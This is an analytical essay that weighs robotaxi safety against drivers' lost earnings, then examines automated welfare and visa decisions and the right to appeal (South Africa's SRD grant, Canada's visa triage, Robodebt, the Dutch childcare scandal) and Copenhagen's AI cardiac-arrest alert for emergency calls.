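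Pay can also rise among people who still drive while people who have stopped suffer serious losses. Suppose 100 drivers earn $10,000 a quarter each, and 20 of them quit for lack of work. If the other 80 pick up some of their passengers and now earn $11,600 each, average pay has risen by 16 per cent but total pay has fallen by 7 per cent. Gridwise's figure for San Francisco does not show whether this happened, because it leaves out what people who stopped driving earn now. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports Gridwise data showing that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

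*Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Atlanta drivers' union blames Waymo for falling pay. However, UCLA Anderson Review describes a study which found that adding robotaxis to a platform's fleet need not harm drivers and might help them, depending on how the platform divides the trips. That is little comfort to drivers where Waymo runs its own app and has no human drivers to share trips with.

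### How many crashes for each job?

The exchange between safety and work can be put in a formula:

injury crashes avoided per job = 0.82 × human crash rate per mile × miles one driver covers in a year

Waymo puts the rate for human drivers at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Assuming a full-time driver covers 160 miles a day for 250 days a year, or 40,000 miles, each full-time job replaced would avoid 0.82 × 3.77 × 0.04 = 0.124 injury crashes a year, or one every eight years. Only about one in 15 of these would have seriously injured or killed someone, so replacing one driver would avoid a crash that severe about once every 125 years.

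For 1,000 jobs, Waymo's figures for each city give these results:

| | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Injury crashes avoided a year per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 242 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 225 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 109 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 56 |
| All five | 3.77 | 0.67 | 124 |

Waymo's cars are about equally safe everywhere, but Waymo estimates that human driving is much more dangerous in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Trading drivers' jobs for safety is therefore four times better in San Francisco.

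If ride-hail drivers crash only half as often as the average driver, 1,000 lost jobs correspond to 49 avoided crashes instead of 124, a drop of more than half because Waymo's own crashes stay the same. But not every robotaxi ride takes a fare from a driver. If half of the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, each lost job corresponds to twice as many avoided crashes. Rides by passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus put extra cars on the road without taking fares from ride-hail drivers.

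The formula also counts a bruise the same as a broken spine, and it leaves out blocked ambulances and new work. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026), for example, describes some former Lyft drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars. The formula counts each vehicle in a crash separately, so two robotaxis that avoid hitting each other would count as two crashes avoided, though this is harmless while nearly all the other cars have human drivers.

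Taxi drivers also get hurt in crashes. At the average rate for human drivers, a person who drives 40,000 miles a year is in a crash that injures someone about once every six and a half years. Most drivers would probably still prefer to decide for themselves whether the pay is worth that risk.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Suppose a city of a million people replaces 1,000 full-time drivers, who each end up in jobs that pay $10,000 a year less. By the formula, the city would have 124 fewer injury crashes a year, eight of them serious or fatal.

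Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) tells a legislator to work out the pleasures and pains an act brings to each person affected, then add them up. The drivers here together lose $10 million a year. The benefit to the city exceeds that loss if avoiding an average injury crash is worth more than $81,000 or, counting only serious ones, more than $1.25 million each. The US transport department values preventing a death at over $13 million. Passengers' savings and Waymo's profits add to the benefits, so the calculation supports deployment on city streets and counts every year of delay as a loss. It does not support deployment on freeways, for which Waymo has published no comparable figures.

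John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up gains and losses across people "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A sensible person may accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. A driver who falls behind with the rent doesn't benefit when a stranger avoids a broken leg. This is a strong objection to the claim that the sum settles the matter, but a weaker argument for keeping the drivers, since the stranger doesn't benefit from the driver's income either.

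### Could the winners pay, and do they?

Economists in the 1930s wanted a test of progress that did not require comparing one person's happiness with another's. Nicholas Kaldor's *Welfare Propositions of Economics and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1939) used the example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Cheaper bread hurt landlords, but everyone else gained enough that they could have compensated the landlords in full and still been better off. Kaldor thought this was enough to call the change an economic improvement, and that whether anyone should pay the landlords was a political question. John Hicks took up the idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* the same year, and it became known as the Kaldor-Hicks test.

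Driverless taxis very likely pass this test. Waymo's driverless mileage grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, a rate of roughly 200 million a year. If every one of those miles had replaced a mile driven by a ride-hail driver, they would have displaced the equivalent of about 5,000 full-time jobs. Full compensation at $10,000 per job would cost $50 million a year, or about $2 a ride over 26 million rides. The average Waymo fare in the San Francisco area is $19.69, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Quartz reports that investors valued the company at $126 billion earlier this year.

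A change can pass the compensation test even if nobody pays the losers anything, so driverless taxis could pass it while leaving drivers worse off. If passengers did compensate the drivers in full, no special test would be needed, because some people would gain and nobody would lose. Hicks later argued that a society which made every such improvement would probably leave almost everyone better off in the long run, since the losers from one change would gain from the next. That may be true of a driver aged 25, but a driver of 60 has less time to benefit from later changes.

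Paying the $2 would meet much of this objection, but it would not replace what some drivers value about the work, such as choosing their own hours. The $10,000 is also only an average, and a driver who finds no other job loses far more.

### Whose complaint is strongest?

T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms and benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that objections to a principle must come from individuals, one at a time. In one of his examples, fallen equipment has trapped a technician, Jones, in a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must free Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as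 serious as his.

With taxis the answer depends on when one compares the complaints. In the imaginary city they look like this:

| | A driver, if the taxis come | A resident, if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows who will be hurt | loses $10,000 a year | keeps an extra 1-in-125,000 yearly risk of a serious injury |
| Afterwards | has lost $10,000 a year | for eight people a year, is seriously injured or dead |

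If complaints are compared before anyone knows who will be injured, the driver's is much stronger. Most people would accept an extra risk of one in 125,000 to avoid losing $10,000, as they do when they choose a longer commute for better pay. This supports delaying the taxis or compensating drivers. If complaints are compared after the injuries have happened, someone with a broken spine has a far stronger complaint than someone with a smaller income, so the taxis should be introduced.

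Scanlon's book takes the second view, and does not give a burden less weight because it was unlikely to fall on any particular person. Driverless cars will also occasionally injure somebody seriously, and that person would have an equally strong complaint. But when complaints are equally strong, Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to decide. Over the 40 million miles in this example, human drivers would seriously injure or kill someone in about eight crashes a year, while Waymo's cars would do so in one crash every two or three years.

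Both versions have an awkward consequence. Judging afterwards seems to forbid almost anything that will eventually kill someone, including ordinary taxis. Scanlon replies that people can demand reasonable care but not the end of all risk. That standard fits the freeway ban well, since a road worker could reasonably object that Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes five months after the first restrictions. *Contractualism and Social Risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) defends judging beforehand. This would let a moderate loss to a known driver block a change almost certain to spare eight people a year from grave injury or death, merely because nobody can say which eight.

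Compensation makes the choice between the two less important. Once drivers have been fully compensated, their complaint largely disappears, and even the 1-in-125,000 risk becomes a reason to allow the taxis.

### Priority to the worse off

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit sets out the view that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". This view is concerned with how badly off someone is, not with whether others have more. Many people who drive for a living have little to fall back on, so their losses would weigh more than equal gains to well-paid passengers and shareholders. If driverless taxis offered only a quieter ride at a similar price, this view could justify keeping them off the roads.

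But they also prevent injuries, and a cyclist with a permanent disability may be worse off than any driver who has had to change jobs, so the extra weight applies on both sides. The view's clearest implication is about who should pay. Under it, moving $2 from a passenger to a displaced driver is worth doing even if some of the money goes to administration.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve criticise the view that the worst outcome should get extra weight in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others* (2009). They argue that when a decision affects only one person, a stranger acting on that person's behalf can reasonably weigh the possible outcomes as the person would. Suppose a driver with no dependants would accept a small risk of injury in return for better pay. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome might stop the driver from taking the job, although nobody else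 stands to lose. A city's decision about taxis affects many people, so the objection does not defeat the view here. But it suggests that officials should ask drivers what they would accept before deciding how bad each outcome is for them.

### Slowing the cars or paying the drivers

Most of the organised response so far has aimed to slow the spread of driverless taxis. Rideshare drivers in Atlanta rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, a measure the Teamsters union supported. This would keep both the software and a job in each car, but the company would lose most of what it saves by not employing a driver.

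The Teamsters (2026) have gone to court to strike down California's new rules of April 2026, which allow companies to test driverless heavy trucks. They argue that the state did not study the consequences properly. The union cites Waymo's incidents as evidence of danger and stresses that trucks can weigh up to 16 times as much as Waymo's taxis. Its interest in drivers' jobs does not make the point about weight wrong. Waymo's record on city streets is weak evidence that a 36-tonne truck at motorway speed would be either safe or dangerous.

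Uber used to be in conflict with labour. It is now working with unions to slow the spread of robotaxis, and wants rules requiring platforms to combine driverless cars with human drivers, according to Stenlund (2026) in *Ubers helomvändning*. Such rules would help Uber and hurt Waymo, because Uber has human drivers and Waymo doesn't. Sellers (2026) concludes in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that the campaign is about Waymo, not employees.

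Whatever Uber's motives, a quota can be judged by its effects. If the imaginary city reserved half of the work for human drivers, it would keep 500 jobs but have 62 more injury crashes a year, about four of them serious. Compensating the other half of the drivers for their losses as well would cost another $5 million a year. Under a quota, the burden of supporting drivers' incomes falls on the people in those crashes, whereas under a levy it falls on passengers. The levy seems much easier to justify, at least on streets where driverless taxis have a good safety record.

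No American state has yet set up such a levy for drivers who lose work to robotaxis. Most ride-hail drivers are legally independent contractors, so they usually cannot claim ordinary unemployment insurance. The cleaning and servicing jobs at Waymo's depots are a form of redeployment, but maintaining a fleet takes fewer people than driving it, or going driverless would save little money.

New South Wales set a precedent after Uber's arrival wiped out much of the value of taxi licences there. From 2018, the Australian state charged one dollar on every taxi and ride-hail trip and used the money to compensate licence holders. Many taxi drivers owned no licence to be compensated for, because they only rented their taxis. A fund for ride-hail drivers could avoid that mistake by basing payments on past earnings, which Uber and Lyft record for every trip.

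## Speed and savings against the right to challenge a decision

A fund that compensated displaced drivers from the platforms' own records would be quick and cheap to run. But it would not compensate a driver correctly if the record was wrong, perhaps because someone else had used the same account. That driver would have to prove a mistake in the platform's database.

Benefit offices that automate their checks often shift the burden of proof to the claimant, although nobody may have decided to do so. A caseworker who doubted a claim once had to investigate it before stopping the payment. An automated system compares the claim with other records, treats a mismatch as proof that the claim is wrong, and stops the payment at once. The claimant then has to show that the record is wrong, sometimes without knowing which record it was.

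Even a very accurate system can leave a lot of people in this position. Suppose one makes a million decisions a year and gets 98 per cent of them right, and that each of the other 20,000 wrongly refuses someone. If one wronged person in ten appeals, and all of them win, 18,000 mistakes still stand. The general rule is:

mistakes left standing = decisions × error rate × (1 − share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)

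A less accurate office that got 96 per cent of decisions right would make 40,000 mistakes. But if 60 per cent of the people it wronged appealed and won, 16,000 mistakes would remain uncorrected, fewer than under the more accurate system. The mistakes may also fall more heavily on some groups than others, as they did in Amsterdam.

### Paying millions of people during a lockdown

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the covid lockdown had left millions without an income. It paid unemployed adults R350 a month. By 25 May the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, had received about 13 million enquiries and applications, 6.3 million of them valid and complete. SASSA (2020) reported that it had paid 116,867 people by the end of May. Six weeks later it had paid 3.4 million, according to SAnews' *Over four million social relief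 grant applications approved* (2020).

Officials probably could not have done this by hand. The agency had 7.56 million applications by mid-July. If each had taken ten minutes to check, 1,000 officials working seven hours a day would have needed about nine months, which was too long for people who needed money for food in June.

The software checked each applicant against the records of other grants, student aid, the government payroll and the Unemployment Insurance Fund, which pays people who lose their jobs. By early June, nearly half of the applications it had processed had failed, over 70 per cent of them because of the unemployment insurance records. On 18 June the agency was telling these applicants to take the matter up with the labour department, according to SAnews' *SASSA clarifies rejected R350 grant applications* (2020).

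By the end of the month, SASSA had obtained a newer copy of the database and found that 85 per cent of the people it had refused on this ground did qualify. On these figures, about 60 per cent of all the early refusals were wrong, and these wrong refusals made up roughly three in ten applications processed. SAnews reports that about 900,000 people potentially qualified after the recheck.

The agency deserves credit for rechecking these cases itself, since one updated file made several hundred thousand appeals unnecessary. It could do so only because the mistakes shared a cause that it was able to find. An applicant told to call the labour department had no way of knowing that so many others had the same problem.

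### When a gift counts as income

The grant continued after the lockdown, and the checks became stricter. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and a check of their bank accounts overrode the other databases if the results conflicted. The system added up the month's deposits and refused the grant if the total was above a threshold, which has been R624 since August 2022.

A woman with no income might receive R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check would count the R700 as her income, and she would lose that month's grant. She could appeal, but the regulations barred appellants from submitting evidence they had not given when they applied, and the online form had nowhere to upload a letter from her brother.

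Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court. They cited a 2021 report which estimated that the system was falsely rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people because its unemployment data were one to two years old. The estimate is based on the age of the data and how often people change jobs, and nobody had counted the actual cases.

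The High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners in January 2025. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) agreed with the government that public money needs safeguards and that it was legitimate to ask applicants what money they had received. But both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He struck down the rules that authorised the database and bank checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence. He also held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so a one-off gift does not count.

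The Treasury argued that no other method could prove people's incomes as reliably on this scale, and that without the bank check the grant would go to people who did not need it. It put the cost of ignoring loans and gifts at up to R60 billion a year, when the state was already spending R250 billion on social grants. The Treasury has a point about the definition. Under Twala's ruling, financial support counts only if the person has a legal right to it, so someone whose sister voluntarily sends R5,000 every month might still qualify. This is a reason to write a better definition, but it does not justify an appeal in which nobody may explain a deposit, and the government conceded in court that the appeal process was too narrow.

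Twala went further and concluded that the state was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but had budgeted for 10.5 million. The Treasury denied that aim and said the checks existed to exclude people who weren't entitled to the grant. If the judge is right, a better database would not resolve the dispute, because the budget depended on wrongly excluding people who qualified.

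The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, said that 15 million people were on the system and that putting officials in charge of the process would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. The judges asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at the agency's offices. The government pointed to new self-help kiosks, which the campaigners said existed only at some offices.

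*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judgment was still pending on 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, now R370 a month, and the government has extended it to March 2028. A permanent policy to replace it is ready for the cabinet, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the court. The campaigners' challenge has therefore delayed a reform that might help the people they represent, a drawback of litigation even when the complaint is justified.

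### Canada's visas: quick approvals and long waits

Canada's immigration department designed a system that seems to avoid South Africa's main problem, because the software can only say yes. It sorts applications for visitor visas by complexity and approves the eligibility of some routine ones. An officer then checks for security or criminal concerns and makes the final decision. Everything else goes to an officer for a full review, and only an officer can refuse. The department started with applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system to all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS*. (IRCC stands for Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada.)

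IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says that the system can assess the eligibility of simple files 87 per cent faster. That figure covers only one step, and only for simple files. The effect on other applicants depends on how the department uses the time saved. Suppose an office has 60 simple files that take ten minutes each and 40 complex ones that take 30 minutes each, for a total of 30 hours. If the simple files now take 87 per cent less time, the office saves almost nine hours. Officers could spend those hours on the complex files, which would shorten everybody's wait. If the department cut staff instead, complex applications would take as long as before.

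*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's own impact assessment of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. In the assessment, the department rated the system's overall impact as moderate, reported "little to no" impact on people's rights and freedoms, and described the algorithm as easy to interpret. Government reviewers had suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept a decision tree, a series of simple branching questions, partly because it is easier to explain.

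None of this helped the applicants, who were trying to work out the criteria from each other's results. One wrote about a friend who had wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. "Is this not enough?" the applicant asked. Others discussed whether an American visa would speed things up, or whether to apply with their families or alone. One had seen the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

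Das and colleagues describe three asymmetries. The department's auditors can understand the system, but applicants cannot. Applicants feel that their treatment depends on their nationality and where they apply, though the official documents present one uniform procedure. The department sees a delay as moderate and reversible, but for an applicant it may mean missing a birth or a wedding. The researchers add that people with routine applications, who already had the least to worry about, get most of the gain in speed.

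The study is good evidence of confusion but weaker evidence about the software. Only about 5 per cent of the more than 3,000 posts were in groups specifically about visitor visas, and the researchers could not tell how the system had sorted anyone's file. The unhelpful letter to the man with the layover came from an officer, since the software never refuses applications. CIC News' *Minister Fraser clarifies how IRCC uses AI in application processing* (2023) notes that under Canada's rules on automated decisions, people denied a service have a right to an understandable explanation. That right is of little use to someone whose file has gone into the slow queue, because there is no refusal to explain while they wait.

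### Two schemes that went badly wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The tax office had a total for the year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the system divided the total by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave her an income of A$1,300 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits, and she had to find old payslips to prove otherwise. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and settled a class action for A$112 million. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme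 called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should examine. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. Much of the harm happened after claims had been selected, when officials demanded a whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made a small mistake in their paperwork or had not paid their full contribution. The courts upheld this harsh reading of the law for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had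 wronged. Early estimates put the number of these parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 30,000.

Both schemes began with good intentions, since few people object to recovering money from those who were not entitled to it. But the royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt started, that the law did not support averaging income in this way. Dutch officials had also received complaints from parents for years. A good aim can excuse an unforeseen mistake, but it is a poor excuse for carrying on once the people in charge have good reason to think that they are taking money from people who don't owe it.

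### Why a person might be owed reasons and a hearing

An operator could accept all the points so far and reply that the solution is a more accurate system. If software makes half as many mistakes as officials do, an applicant who insists on a hearing seems to be asking for a less accurate process.

One answer is that a hearing provides facts the system does not have. Only the woman with the R700 deposit knows what it was for, and no amount of computing power could work that out from her bank statement. The right to be heard is a way to improve accuracy here, so the two do not compete.

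A second answer is that accuracy measures how well a system applies a rule, not whether the rule is lawful. Software that applied Robodebt's averaging formula without error would have been perfectly accurate by that measure, but every decision would still have been unlawful. Giving people the reasons for a decision lets them object to the rule, when otherwise they could do little more than ask the office to repeat the calculation.

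Another argument for the right to challenge a decision does not depend on results. A government that takes away someone's means of buying food owes that person an explanation, just as it would if an official had made the decision. At the South African appeal, the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that the court allowed to take part, argued that a decision about survival support requires "individualised, intelligible reasons" (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This is a persuasive case for giving reasons, which takes little effort, but a less persuasive one for holding hearings. If hearings almost never changed a correct decision and each one delayed somebody else's grant by a day, showing respect to one applicant would harm another.

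In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the United States Supreme Court held that officials must offer people a hearing before cutting off their welfare, because someone entitled to it may have nothing to live on while waiting for a decision. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the extra procedure would cost the government. It considered losing disability benefits less severe than losing welfare because people did not have to be poor to receive disability benefits.

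By that test, a grant worth less than half of the food poverty line has a strong claim to the stricter protection. But the protection is expensive. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the court that applicants lodge about a million appeals a month. Paying each of them R370 for a month while they waited would cost R4.4 billion a year, less than 2 per cent of what South Africa was spending on grants. If the offer led every rejected applicant to appeal, the cost would be R25 billion a year, based on the roughly 5.7 million applications that failed in March 2023. It would cost less to follow *Goldberg* and keep paying only those who were already receiving the grant when the system flagged them.

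### The case for the machine

Delay also harms applicants, and a right to a hearing does little for someone still waiting for a first decision. The best argument for automation in any of these cases is that the agency paid three million South Africans between the end of May and mid-July 2020. Interviewing them all would have shown them more respect, but most would have been left without money that winter.

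Software should also be compared with how human officials actually work. Canadian officers sent out refusals so vague that applicants had to ask strangers what they meant. Software can do better at low cost. The South African system has to identify which database produced the match, so it could also tell the applicant which record it was, how old it was and whom to contact. According to Roberts, the government says it already gives applicants the reason for a refusal, and that they can then correct the database concerned. That is better than a refusal with no reason, but it still leaves applicants to correct the government's records.

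These points support automating the first decision, but they are a much weaker argument for automating the appeal, where there are fewer cases and each is in dispute. Even a million appeals a month, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,200 full-time officials, which is a lot of people but a manageable number. The number of appeals might also fall quickly as officials corrected wrong records. The system rechecks every recipient each month, so an uncorrected error can produce the same refusal, and presumably the same appeal, repeatedly.

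### What appeal figures can show

Very few South African appeals succeed. The Citizen reported in 2024 that the department had approved about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals, and Brickhill put the refusal rate at 99 per cent. Brickhill called the low success rate "a massive red flag". John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, attributed it to thorough checking and said most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

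The figure by itself supports neither of them. It would be low if nearly all of the refusals were right, but also if the records behind them were faulty, because the regulations allowed the tribunal to consult only the records used for the first decision. Appeals were also slow. In a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, the government said it had received 3.6 million appeals about the grant since late June 2022 and had decided one in seven. Most of the others were still within the official 90-day limit, which is a long time to wait for money meant for food.

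Appeals succeed much more often when the tribunal can hear new evidence. The Ministry of Justice reports that claimants won 58 per cent of the British benefit cases that tribunals decided at a hearing between October and December 2025. Law Centre NI reports that claimants in Northern Ireland did better at oral hearings than when the tribunal only read the papers, and that 54 per cent won in person compared with 49 per cent by remote link. People with stronger cases may be more likely to turn up, so the hearing itself may not explain the whole difference.

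The British figure of 58 per cent is the share of appeals that succeed. The share of all benefit decisions that are wrong may be much lower, because people who expect to lose seldom appeal. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 people, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 2,000 of those wrongly refused and 1,400 of the others appeal, and the tribunal decides every case correctly, 59 per cent of appeals succeed although only 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The success rate also leaves out the 8,000 people who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

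A successful appeal may help only the person who brought it and leave the system unchanged. In 2017, members of an Australian tribunal began setting aside Robodebt debts because income averaging did not prove that the person owed anything. The government did not contest those rulings in a higher court, where a defeat would have set a precedent, and it kept issuing the same kind of debt for more than two years.

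An operator can measure how many people its system wrongs without waiting for them to complain. The South African agency could pick 2,000 refusals at random each year, have officials call the applicants to ask about the deposits or old records behind each refusal, and count how many were wrong. That would measure the error rate to within about two percentage points. Two courts have now heard the dispute over whether the system wrongly excludes a third of applicants or hardly any, and neither had such a count.

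## How analysts map the conflicts in a working system: emergency calls in Copenhagen

Copenhagen's ambulance service, unlike the South African grants agency, has counted its system's mistakes. Its software listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher when the patient's heart has probably stopped. Researchers tested the software on more than 100,000 old calls and then in a randomised trial. The tests showed how often it was right, but not whether callers should know that it is listening, or who waits longer for an ambulance when it is wrong. About 30 experts examined the system using Z-Inspection, one of several methods for finding such conflicts, and their account is detailed enough to try three other methods on the same case.

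### Listening for cardiac arrest

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent for every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so somebody else has to call. The dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says, explain how to do chest compressions (CPR), and send an ambulance and a doctor. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 1 per cent of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so each of some 65 dispatchers handles 10 to 20 a year. Slides from the ambulance service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, titled *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), report that the region had about 1,300 arrests a year and that nobody recognised some 230 of them during the call.

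Corti, a Danish start-up, began developing the model with the service in 2016. The software transcribes the conversation and, every second, estimates the probability of cardiac arrest. If the caller says the patient is unconscious, the estimate rises, and if the caller then mentions blue lips, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. An earlier version also used background sounds, because a dying patient's gasps are a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and scraping chairs sound similar and set off so many false alarms that the developers restricted the model to words.

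The first study, published in 2019, ran the model on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The model took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It also recognised more of them, according to *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems*, and it did about as well on live calls in 2018 and 2019:

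| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised, 2014 | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Arrests recognised, 2018–19 | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Suspected arrests that were real, 2014 | 20.9% | 33.0% |
| Suspected arrests that were real, 2018–19 | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The price of catching more arrests was that more than four in five of the live alerts were false.

### A trial of the alert

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether the alert helped dispatchers. From September 2018 to December 2019, they randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert when the model suspected an arrest. The main analysis covers 654 calls in which the suspected arrest was real.

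| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% | 0.15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 0.90 |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% | 0.47 |

The alert made no significant difference to what dispatchers did. On average, it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest, but it did not make them recognise it faster. In 22 cases they missed a real arrest with the alert on the screen.

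The trial left little room for improvement, though. The researchers designed it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but it covered only cardiac arrests that the model had caught, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of those without help. Even if they had followed every alert, the gain would have been only 9.5 points. The observed gain was 2.6 points, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of nearly seven points. If the observed gain is real, dispatchers who see the alert recognise about one more arrest for every 38 that the model catches. The trial is good evidence that the alert had little influence on dispatchers, but weaker evidence that it is useless.

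The trial also did not follow what happened to patients, although the 2017 slides had listed survival among the things to study. The researchers thought that would take several cities or about eight years. The main analysis excluded false alarms, so it does not show whether the alerts led dispatchers to send more ambulances to people who did not need them.

The service put the alert into routine use in autumn 2020, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), Region Hovedstaden's catalogue of its AI projects, describes the alert as permanent decision support, under a heading that translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". Freddy Lippert, the service's director, says in the catalogue that the system makes it possible to recognise 10 per cent more cardiac arrests. That is possible only if dispatchers act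 on the alerts, and the trial report, which Lippert co-authored, had found no sign that they did.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, is also generous in crediting a group of technologies that includes AI-assisted dispatch with improving survival. The Copenhagen trial offers no support for that claim. Corti has helped a Danish researcher train a model that recognises strokes from calls, according to Præhospitalt Center's *Årsrapport 2024 forskning*. Public documents do not make clear whether Copenhagen's dispatchers still see the cardiac arrest alert in 2026.

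### Z-Inspection, step by step

Zicari and colleagues based Z-Inspection on guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group published for the European Commission in 2019. The first step is to choose assessors and check them for conflicts of interest. The Copenhagen group included philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. It excluded Corti because of the company's commercial interest. However, it worked closely with the ambulance service, and two of the trial's researchers co-wrote the assessment. The group signed no confidentiality agreement with Corti, which kept it independent of the company but meant that it never saw how the model worked and that several technical questions went unanswered.

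Next, the group wrote scenarios describing what happens during a call, who is involved and what each wants. Everyone wants the patient to live. Callers also want instructions they can follow, families want to know that nobody made a mistake, the hospital system wants efficiency and a good reputation, and Corti wants profits and satisfied customers.

In workshops on these scenarios, the group learned that the model missed more cardiac arrests when the caller was in another room, had a heavy dialect or did not speak Danish. Some dispatchers speak English or German, so they may well understand callers who do not speak Danish better than the model does. The group also noted that callers do not know software is analysing their words. Only the dispatchers had given written consent to the trial, and the regional ethics committee had waived its review.

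The experts first described the problems in their own words. Four working groups then translated them into the terms of the European guidelines, and a final workshop merged the results. Zicari and colleagues admit that the fixed vocabulary cost them some nuance, but without it they "would have discussed interminably". They ended up with ten issues and nine tensions:

| Tension | What it means for the emergency line |
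|---|---|
| Autonomy and accuracy | Whether a person or the software should have the last word |
| Privacy and accuracy | More recordings may improve the model but expose more callers |
| Autonomy and quality of service | Whose consent a trial needs when every second counts |
| Fairness and accuracy | The model may work well on average but badly for some minorities |
| Safety and efficiency | False alarms can lead to needless treatment |
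| Accuracy and explainability | A model that can give reasons may find fewer arrests |
| Security and accessibility | Openness about the system may help attackers |
| Utility and economic interests | The alert should improve care without disrupting it |
| Safety and convenience | Trials make systems safer but cost time and money |

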